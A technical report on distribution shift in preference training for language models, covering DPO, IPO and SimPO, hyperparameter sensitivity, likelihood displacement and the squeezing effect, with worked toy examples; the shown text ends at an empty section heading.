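# Distribution shift between preference data and the model being trained, and the sensitivity of alignment training

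## Preference training and where its data comes from

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. It usually comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers to requests. The data for preference training consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer proposes an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The rejected answer advises the student to use being busy as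 an excuse and leave the professor to deal with it.

The label can come from a human judge or from a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The answers can come from people, other language models, the model before preference training, or the current model during training. A common argument is that if the answers differ from what the model would write, results depend heavily on hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the engineer chooses before training) and on the random seed (the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of a run). According to this argument, using fresh answers from the current model would fix the problem. Testing this requires the mathematics of the training loss and more precise terms than the literature uses.

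### From pairs to a loss

Judges do not always agree, and the standard model of their choices allows for this. Suppose each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the judge perceives that reward plus some random noise and picks the answer that looks better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

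If two answers have equal reward, judges are equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

Given a reward, what should training aim for? Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, π_ref. The usual aim is high reward without straying far from the reference:

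$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that the policy itself would give. The number β (beta) sets the price of that distance. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

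The best policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with higher reward. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, but it is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it directly is infeasible.

The older route around this obstacle is reinforcement learning from human feedback: fit a reward model to the pairs, then let the policy write answers and adjust it towards those that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter one, known as DPO. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

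$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels as soon as this expression enters the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is a difference of log-ratios, here written Δ, with y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big]$$

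Minimising this loss needs no reward model and no sampling during training. The original objective averages over answers drawn from the policy, while the DPO loss averages over answers in a dataset D, whoever wrote them. With unlimited data that covers every answer, the two have the same optimum, so DPO can in principle use answers from any source. This guarantee doesn't hold for real datasets, which is the source of the dispute about distribution shift (the difference between the distribution the training answers came from and the policy's own).

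Two other losses recur in the experiments. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, noticed what happens to DPO when one answer always beats another. The Bradley-Terry model can only express certainty through an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability whatever the value of β. Real data look like this more often than one might expect. If true opinion favours an answer by 80 to 20 but the dataset holds a single judgement, the data show 100 to 0. Their remedy, IPO, replaces the open-ended push with a fixed target:

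$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

When two answers are equally likely under the reference model and judges always prefer one of them, DPO's optimum gives the preferred answer probability 1 at every β (τ in the IPO paper). IPO's optimum gives it probability 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model altogether. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, where |y| is the answer's length, and asks for a margin γ between chosen and rejected:

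$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

### What the settings control

In DPO, β controls how quickly a preference pair's influence on the policy fades. Each update raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of σ(−βΔ), where Δ is how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown relative to the reference model. The weight starts at one half for every pair because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.27 when Δ reaches 10, but with β = 0.01, Δ must reach 100. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference before the updates weaken. The β in SimPO is a different quantity that only scales the score difference. Good values for it are around 2.0 to 2.5,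 whereas Meng and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO.

No single value of β is best in every case. In one of their setups, a Mistral model trained on a public dataset, a smaller β gave better results despite a larger KL divergence. In another, with a Llama 3 model, they mention that a β as high as 10 did well. Lambert also writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the best β depends on the model and data.

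SimPO's margin γ sets how far the chosen answer must score above the rejected one. With β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6, the modelled preference reaches 50% only when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 0.8. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, their models ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but answer quality rose and then fell, so accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to choosing γ.

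Preference training uses a much lower learning rate, which sets the size of each update, than other training does. Meng and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and searched between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for preference training, which is twenty to nearly seventy times lower. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after people discovered how low the rate had to be. SimPO has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, and Meng and colleagues, who designed it, credit small updates, varied data and the robustness of large models with keeping it there.

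The number of training steps matters for a related reason. Lambert describes DPO as stepping towards the exact solution that β defines. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), adds that the KL constraint holds only at that solution and does not restrain the policy on the way there. Most runs stop before reaching it. Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three passes over the data and settled on one. Where each pair carries a single judgement, the solution itself is degenerate and does not depend on β, so in practice much of the regularisation comes from the learning rate and the stopping point. This is a reason to expect some dependence on hyperparameters regardless of who wrote the answers.

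### Who wrote the answers, and when

External data consists of answers written by other models or by people. Self-generated data consists of answers sampled from the model before preference training and then kept fixed. On-policy data, in the strict sense, consists of answers sampled from the current policy at each update; all other data is off-policy. Self-generated data is therefore on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the policy.

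The refresh schedule is how often training replaces its answers with new ones from the current policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it by a single number, s, which is how many updates pass before the current policy is copied into the answer generator again. Offline training never refreshes (s is infinite), and iterative training refreshes after each full pass over the prompts. Semi-online training refreshes every s steps, with s set to 5, 10 or 100 in their experiments, and online training refreshes at every step (s = 1). An answer's staleness is the number of updates between the policy that wrote it and the policy now training on it.

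Suppose one pass over the prompts takes 500 updates, training makes three passes, and the student's question about the late assignment comes up after 247, 747 and 1,247 updates. If the answers come from the model itself, their staleness at each visit is as follows.

| Schedule | New answers | Staleness at each visit |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | never | 247, 747, 1,247 |
| Iterative | after each pass of 500 updates | 247, 247, 247 |
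| Semi-online, s = 100 | every 100 updates | 47, 47, 47 |
| Semi-online, s = 10 | every 10 updates | 7, 7, 7 |
| Online | every update | 0, 0, 0 |

For example, the starting model might write one polite reply and one curt one to a prompt. Offline training uses this pair three times, and by the third it may be lowering the probability of a curt reply that the policy would no longer write. Under the iterative schedule, the second time the prompt is used, it is paired with two new replies from the model after 500 updates. If both are polite, the label depends on a smaller difference, such as whether the reply names a date. In semi-online training at s = 10, the replies would come from a model seven updates old, and in online training they would come from the current model. With external data, one reply might instead come from a person and the other from a larger model. Staleness is undefined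 for such a pair because no earlier version of the policy wrote it.

Changing how often the preference data is refreshed also changes other parts of training. New answers need new labels, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) identifies the repeated calls to a human annotator or reward model as the main overhead of online methods. Some prompts also stop yielding pairs. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, they had to skip any problem whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, which removed roughly half of each batch. They also sometimes updated the reference model along with the generator. In those runs, β controls how closely the policy stays to a new reference model after each refresh, so comparing schedules no longer isolates the effect of data freshness.

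Papers use these terms differently, and "off-policy" varies the most. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) use "off-policy" for answers that the starting model wrote before training, and "offline" for answers from elsewhere, such as a stronger model. Lanchantin and colleagues use "off-policy" for settings where another model wrote the answers. Meng and colleagues call data from the starting model "closer to an on-policy setting", and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* counts data from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) uses "on-policy" for two answers sampled from the current policy and ranked by a reward model. A self-generated dataset can therefore be called off-policy in one paper and nearly on-policy in another, even when the papers don't disagree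 about the facts.

"On-policy" is used most loosely for a method that samples no answers from the policy. For people reusing public datasets without access to the source model, Rafailov and colleagues advised fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, then using the result as the reference model. This brings the policy closer to the existing data instead of sampling new data from the policy. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), a study of models that handle images, uses the same method under the label "on-policy approximation".

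### What "sensitive" means

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as stable and said it needed little hyperparameter tuning. A year later, Meng and colleagues found that tuning was crucial for every offline method they tried, including DPO, and suspected that earlier work had underestimated how much tuning matters. Neither claim is a measurement of sensitivity, so it helps to specify what would count as one.

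For a fixed loss, starting model, set of prompts, data source and refresh schedule, let S(c, t, z) be the true score of a run with hyperparameters c, stopped after t updates, with random seed z. The true score is the one the run would get on an endless supply of test questions. Sensitivity to a hyperparameter, the number of updates or the seed is the spread of S when that factor varies over a stated range and all else stays fixed. The spread can be the highest score minus the lowest for a hyperparameter, and the standard deviation for the seed. Experimenters can observe only S plus evaluation noise, which comes from the finite set of test questions, the randomness in sampling answers and the inconsistency of the judge.

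The figures below are invented win rates, in per cent, for two methods, each with four hyperparameter settings and three seeds per setting.

| Setting | Method A: three seeds | A: mean | Method B: three seeds | B: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41, 43, 45 | 43 | 42, 43, 44 | 43 |
| 2 | 46, 49, 52 | 49 | 44, 45, 46 | 45 |
| 3 | 28, 34, 40 | 34 | 41, 42, 43 | 42 |
| 4 | 17, 22, 27 | 22 | 37, 38, 39 | 38 |

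Method A has a higher best score than method B, 49 against 45 for the best setting and 52 against 46 for the best single run, but its average over the grid is lower, 37 against 42. Its mean scores for each setting span 27 points, against 7 for B, and its standard deviation over seeds averages 4 points, against 1 for B. If the evaluation noise has a standard error of 1 point, it could account for all of B's spread over seeds but not A's. A paper that printed only the best run of each method would accurately report that A wins by six points.

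Published results usually give the best score. Meng and colleagues tuned each method and reported its best performance. This is a fair way to compare the methods at their best, though the number of settings tried for each still matters. The values they list combine to 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO, and the best score from more runs is more likely to be high by luck.

The standard errors in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics results are based on "50 random seeds", which are 50 sampled solutions to each problem, not 50 training runs. They therefore measure evaluation noise but not variation between training runs. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. By simple counting statistics, a raw win rate near 50% on this benchmark has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

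The range stated in the definition also matters. Removing SimPO's margin lowered the length-controlled win rate (the AlpacaEval 2 score corrected for answer length) of Meng and colleagues' Mistral model by 4.7 points with external data and 1.2 points with self-generated data. The larger drop may not reflect greater sensitivity under external data, because the tuned margin was 1.6 with external data and 0.3 with self-generated data, so setting it to zero was a much larger change in the first case. The starting models also differed.

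A training method can improve performance without reducing sensitivity to hyperparameters. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning in general, measures performance and sensitivity separately and finds that some normalisation techniques increased both. Evidence that on-policy data raises the best score therefore does not by itself show that it reduces sensitivity.

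### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument can take a form that experiments could refute.

1. External answers are often improbable under the policy.
2. Training on them leaves the policy's behaviour on its own likely answers underdetermined.
3. Hyperparameters and random seeds then decide the outcome.
4. On-policy data removes the problem.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* comes close to asserting the whole chain. It attributes slow convergence and unstable gradients to the mismatch between policy and data, and concludes that DPO is "inherently sensitive to distribution shift". But the harm it names is a less accurate implicit reward, meaning that the log-ratio DPO trains ranks answers less accurately. This is different from the claim in premise 3, because a method can be reliably worse under distribution shift across all seeds and settings.

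Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate underdetermination with three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and a dataset that compares only the first two. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities but does not constrain the third. If the ratio should be 3 to 1, the policies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) both minimize the loss, although the second almost always gives an answer that no judge has seen. The same underdetermination appears in real models as likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer itself loses probability to answers outside the pair.

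The step from there to premise 3 is larger than it looks. Even when a loss has many solutions, an optimiser that always starts from the reference model may well reach the same one every time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran small three-answer experiments with ten seeds per setting, including one setting with a comparison missing from the data, and the confidence intervals were so narrow that they are hard to see on the plots. A three-parameter toy model is weak evidence about a network with billions of parameters, but it does show that underdetermination and seed variance are separate, so seed variance has to be measured.

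Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that online methods produced clearly better policies than offline ones, and that neither data coverage nor data quality could convincingly explain the gap on its own. This result concerns policy performance rather than training stability. On stability, however, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns, citing earlier work, that relying too heavily on on-policy data is likely to make training unstable and can significantly reduce performance.

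## What the loss does to answers the model would rarely write

According to premise 2, training a model on answers it would rarely write does not fully determine how it behaves on the answers it is likely to write. The gradient of the DPO loss supports this. This lack of constraint does damage mainly because different answers share parameters, as they do in any neural network.

### What the gradient leaves open

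For one preference pair, gradient descent moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The weight σ(−βΔ) starts at one half and shrinks as Δ grows. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they affect only this weight.

The loss depends on the policy only through Δ, the margin between the two log-ratios. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 3 and the rejected answer's by 7, Δ rises by 4 and the loss falls, although the policy now writes the chosen answer a twentieth as often as before.

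Whether this happens depends on how the policy stores its probabilities. In the simplest case, each answer has its own score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The derivative of log π(y_k | x) with respect to the logits is e_k − π, where e_k has a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The π terms in the bracket cancel, leaving e_w − e_l. Each update therefore raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The chosen answer's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is positive, so with separate logits the chosen answer always becomes more likely.

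A related theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* states that one DPO step raises an answer's probability if its win rate in the data is higher than the win rate the policy implies, and lowers it if its win rate is lower. At the start of training, the implied win rate is one half for every answer, however improbable. The theorem does not account for the influence of one answer on another.

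### Four answers, one loss

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A to D, with the reference probabilities in the table. Training raises the chosen answer's logit by 2 and lowers the rejected answer's by 2, so Δ = 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51 in every trained column. The last column uses a different kind of policy, explained below.

| Answer | Reference | C over D, separate logits | B over A, separate logits | C over D, shared feature |
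|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.000006 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0000001 |

When the pair consists of the two rare answers, the policy still writes A or B 93% of the time, and the odds between them do not change. The same change in the logits reverses the policy's behaviour when B is the chosen answer and A the rejected one.

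Sampling from the policy produces the useful kind of pair more often. Two independent draws from the reference model give one A and one B 46% of the time, and one C and one D about once in 5,000 tries. WPO, a later method, builds on this by giving more weight to pairs the current policy would probably write.

With separate logits, training on rare pairs wastes effort but does no harm. A and B keep the same odds relative to each other whatever the random seed, so nothing in this setup would make results erratic.

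### When answers share a feature

A language model uses the same parameters for every answer instead of a separate logit for each, so an update on one pair also affects other answers. As an extreme case, suppose the policy has a single adjustable parameter, and each answer's logit changes by that parameter times a fixed feature value of +1 for A, 0 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D. The feature might run from agreement to refusal, with A as "Yes", C as "No" and D as "Never".

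The preferred answer is now C and the rejected answer is D. Raising the parameter by 1 lowers C's logit by 1 and D's by 2, which increases the margin by 1, so DPO raises the parameter. By the time Δ reaches 4, C's probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.000006, and the probability of A, which appears in no pair, has risen to 0.99. The loss is the same as in the other two columns.

With more features, the change in answer k's logit is proportional to the inner product of k's feature vector with the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' feature vectors. The logit rises when this product is positive, even if answer k does not resemble the chosen answer.

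### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the real counterpart of this example likelihood displacement. It occurs when training reduces the loss while the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls. The paper calls it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Google DeepMind's comparison of online and offline methods also found that the chosen answers' probability fell.

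Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, long answers or large numbers of pairs. Razin and colleagues removed these factors by training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO for 100 updates. They did ten runs per setting, each with a different prompt, and kept the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

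Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its worst, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained the probability it lost. Harmful shifts, like the one from "No" toward "Yes", tended to occur when the two answers in a pair were similar.

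The damage depended on when training stopped. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five updates. After 25, the probability of a lower-case "no" had risen by 0.90, and after 100, two spellings of "no" shared most of the probability. A model stopped after five updates would often have agreed with statements it would have rejected after 25.

Their theory has the same form as the one-parameter example. A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of a hidden state, which summarises the text so far, and a vector stored for that token. Training on a pair of one-token answers moves the hidden state towards W_w − W_l, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This changes every other token's logit in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that difference. The chosen token's probability rises less, or falls, when its vector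 resembles the rejected token's and when the vectors of other probable tokens have large inner products with the difference.

For longer answers the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score compares H_w and H_l, the sums of the model's hidden states over the chosen and the rejected answer, and is higher when the pair is more similar. Researchers ranked the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. In every model, higher-scoring subsets produced larger falls in the chosen answers' log-probability. In the lowest-scoring subsets, that log-probability rose. Edit distance, which compares the wording of the two answers, did not predict the outcome.

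Experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* are consistent with this. One training step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly changed unrelated answers. It also made an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely, which the paper attributes partly to such correlations between pairs.

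### The squeezing effect

Displacement as Razin and colleagues describe it depends on how similar answers are, not how probable they are. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a mechanism that does depend on probability. They first consider only the push on the rejected answer. If each answer has its own logit, a step of size c that lowers log π(y_l) changes the logits by c(π − e_l). Every other answer's logit rises by c times its current probability, so common answers gain much more than rare ones, which gain almost nothing.

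Rejecting an answer that the policy would rarely write concentrates probability on its most likely answer and lowers the probability of all the others. In the four-answer example with c = 2, pushing down D raises A from 0.60 to 0.71. D started at only 0.01, so most of A's gain comes from B, which falls from 0.38 to 0.29. C falls to 0.004. Pushing down A instead raises B to 0.74 and leaves C and D near 0.01.

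Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For logistic regression, they prove that the rejected label always loses probability and that the most probable of the remaining labels always gains it. They also show that the other labels tend to lose probability when the distribution is sharply peaked. The effect grows stronger as the rejected label becomes less probable and as the learning rate rises.

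This seems to contradict the calculation for DPO with separate logits, where the π terms cancelled. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the upward push offsets the squeeze when the chosen and rejected tokens follow identical text, as they do at the first token where two answers diverge. After that token, the preceding texts differ and the cancellation is only partial. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work, so their proof covers a simpler situation than DPO.

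Their experiments show the predicted pattern. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from public datasets. They tracked the probabilities of chosen answers, rejected answers, paraphrases and unrelated text, all of which eventually fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Together, these tokens may not form a good or even coherent answer.

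If improbable rejected answers cause the squeeze, making them more probable beforehand should weaken it. They tested this by including the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning and then running DPO as usual. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than the baseline, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as judge, and the other answers lost probability more slowly. This is good evidence that the initial probability of rejected answers matters, but it comes from one model on one dataset, and most practitioners make far fewer passes.

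Ren and Sutherland argue that on-policy data should help because the rejected answers then have high probability under the model. They did not measure the dynamics of on-policy DPO, because its answers change throughout training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the squeeze intensifies late in DPO, when training has already made the rejected answers improbable. By this reasoning, self-generated data offers only temporary protection, since the same would happen to a model's own answers if training kept reusing them.

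Later work has found squeezing outside DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a minimal softmax classifier and proposes shrinking the gradient for answers in the extreme tail. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where the policy normally trains on its own recent answers, and links it to less diverse output. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a negative update in such training raises the logit of the most probable alternative token the most. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same rule and warns that diversity can collapse irreversibly. Training on fresh samples rarely pushes down an improbable answer, but these results suggest that probability can still concentrate.

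### Do gradients vanish on off-policy answers?

In *P²-DPO*, a study of models that handle images, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that DPO barely learns from strictly off-policy answers. They argue that as π_ref approaches zero, the implicit reward of the chosen answer, β log(π/π_ref), goes to infinity, so the weight σ(−βΔ) goes to zero and the update disappears.

The limit is valid only if π stays fixed while π_ref shrinks. In DPO the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so π/π_ref is initially 1 whether the answer's probability is 10⁻² or 10⁻³⁰. The implicit reward is 0 and the weight is one half. The weight gets close to zero only after training has made the preferred answer far more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model.

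At the token level, the first updates are, if anything, larger for improbable answers. The update to the logit of a chosen token with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.99 when p is 0.01 and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. The loss can saturate while the chosen answer is still too unlikely to appear in practice. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises a chosen answer's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. The implicit reward is then 0.1 × ln(10²⁰), or about 4.6. If the rejected answer's ratio has not changed, the pair's weight is about 0.01, so it has almost no further effect on training. The policy would still write the chosen answer only about once in ten billion samples.

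An answer's total probability is an unreliable guide to whether the model would write something like it, because every long answer has a tiny probability. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7 has a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Zhang and colleagues define an answer as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small constant, but a fixed constant could exclude long answers that the model itself had just written. The average log-probability per token is a better guide.

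### The 3D-properties

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports such averages, which support premise 1. Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English language model, gave its own solutions to mathematics problems an average log-probability of about −0.36 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.70. The typical probability was about 0.32 for solutions by Qwen1.5-7B, a model from another developer, and between 0.24 and 0.28 for the dataset's reference solutions. At these averages, a 100-token solution of Baichuan2-33B's own is at least 10⁴⁰ times as probable under the model as a reference solution of the same length.

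The title refers to three effects that Yan and colleagues attribute to DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, degradation into merely suppressing rejected answers, and dispersion of probability to answers outside the data. They derive the first two from the ratio of the loss's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_l \mid x)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

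As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit (for β below 1) and the chosen answer's derivative vanishes.

This imbalance comes largely from taking derivatives with respect to probabilities. Training adjusts parameters, which act on the logits, and a logit has very little effect on a very small probability, which cancels the large derivative. With respect to log-probabilities, the derivatives for the chosen and rejected answers are exactly equal in size throughout training. Yan and colleagues concede in an appendix that token-level gradients are of similar scale, but argue that the effects still arise over whole sequences.

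Their toy model nevertheless shows dispersion. A three-layer network assigns probabilities to ten answers for each of four prompts, and two of the answers never appear in a preference pair. When chosen and rejected answers started at a probability of 0.12, the probability of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while that of the unseen answers increased. To imitate off-policy data, Yan and colleagues lowered the starting probability to 0.02. Dispersion was mildest when chosen and rejected answers both started high. The model trained on the same few pairs for 500 passes, and the researchers present it as an exaggerated version of the effect.

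In the test on real models, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each of the training competition problems in MATH, and GPT-4 picked the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. The external alternatives were the dataset's own solutions for the chosen answers and Qwen1.5-7B's solutions for the rejected ones. The table gives the percentage of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, and the change in the 33B model's average log-probability per token.

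| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B, MATH | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE-Math | Change, chosen | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 6.0 | 25.7 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 29.9 | 80.2 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 29.2 | 72.2 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | 4.3 | 28.2 | 74.8 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
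| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 3.2 | 28.6 | 80.2 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that adding off-policy data weakens DPO. The 13B model's results are their clearest evidence, since every combination that included external answers left it worse at MATH than no preference training. But its "on-policy" answers came from the 33B model, because the 13B model could not write enough good solutions. By this report's definition, all of the 13B model's preference data was therefore external, though some came from a closely related model with the same training data.

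The 33B model's four MATH scores are within 1.7 points of one another, and each has a standard error of about 1 point on 2,000 test problems. On SuperCLUE-Math, a second test set, the fully external pairs tied with the fully self-generated ones. The four sources differ in quality and style as well as in probability under the policy.

The log-probabilities only partly fit the proposed mechanism. As Yan and colleagues emphasise, the probability of rejected answers fell least with self-generated pairs. But those pairs, which gave the best results, were also the only ones that made chosen answers less probable. The 13B model shows the same pattern. Displacement of the chosen answers therefore cannot explain why the external pairs gave worse results.

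An identity helps to explain this pattern. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an argument that DPO must lower the chosen answer's probability, because the expected log-ratio is tied to a KL divergence. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. If both answers in each pair are such draws, it follows that

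$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\Big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}{2} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The chosen answers' probability falls whenever the divergence exceeds half the average margin, but the fall is not inevitable, contrary to the argument. External answers are not under this constraint, so their average log-ratio can rise freely. The identity applies only roughly to the best and worst of eight samples, but it shows that a fall in the chosen answers' probability can be an ordinary consequence of using the model's own answers.

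### How β, the learning rate and the stopping point act

The policy can change a lot before Δ grows large enough for a pair's influence to fade. In the shared-feature example, the probability of answer A has risen from 0.60 to 0.72 when Δ is 0.5, and it reaches 0.99 when Δ is 4. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.49 at the first point and 0.40 at the second, so the push is still close to full strength after the policy has collapsed onto one answer. With β = 1, the weight at Δ = 4 would be 0.02. Real answers spread Δ over hundreds of tokens, so these numbers don't apply to them.

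β also multiplies the whole gradient. Under plain gradient descent a smaller β would therefore mean smaller steps at the start. The optimisers in common use, such as Adam and RMSProp, rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients and remove most of this effect.

In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, the learning rate appears inside exponentials, so raising it strengthens the squeeze disproportionately. Whether displacement occurs at all depends less on the learning rate. Razin and colleagues got similar results in their one-token DPO experiments at rates of 5 × 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. With IPO, they had to lower the rate to 10⁻⁸ because higher rates made training unstable.

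Stopping training earlier or later can reverse the direction of the result. In Ren and Sutherland's runs across several models, the chosen answer's probability first rose and then fell, as in the toy model of Yan and colleagues. So two runs with the same data and settings could end on opposite sides of the peak if one went on longer. These results give reason to expect sensitivity, but they don't measure it.

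### Displacement with the model's own answers

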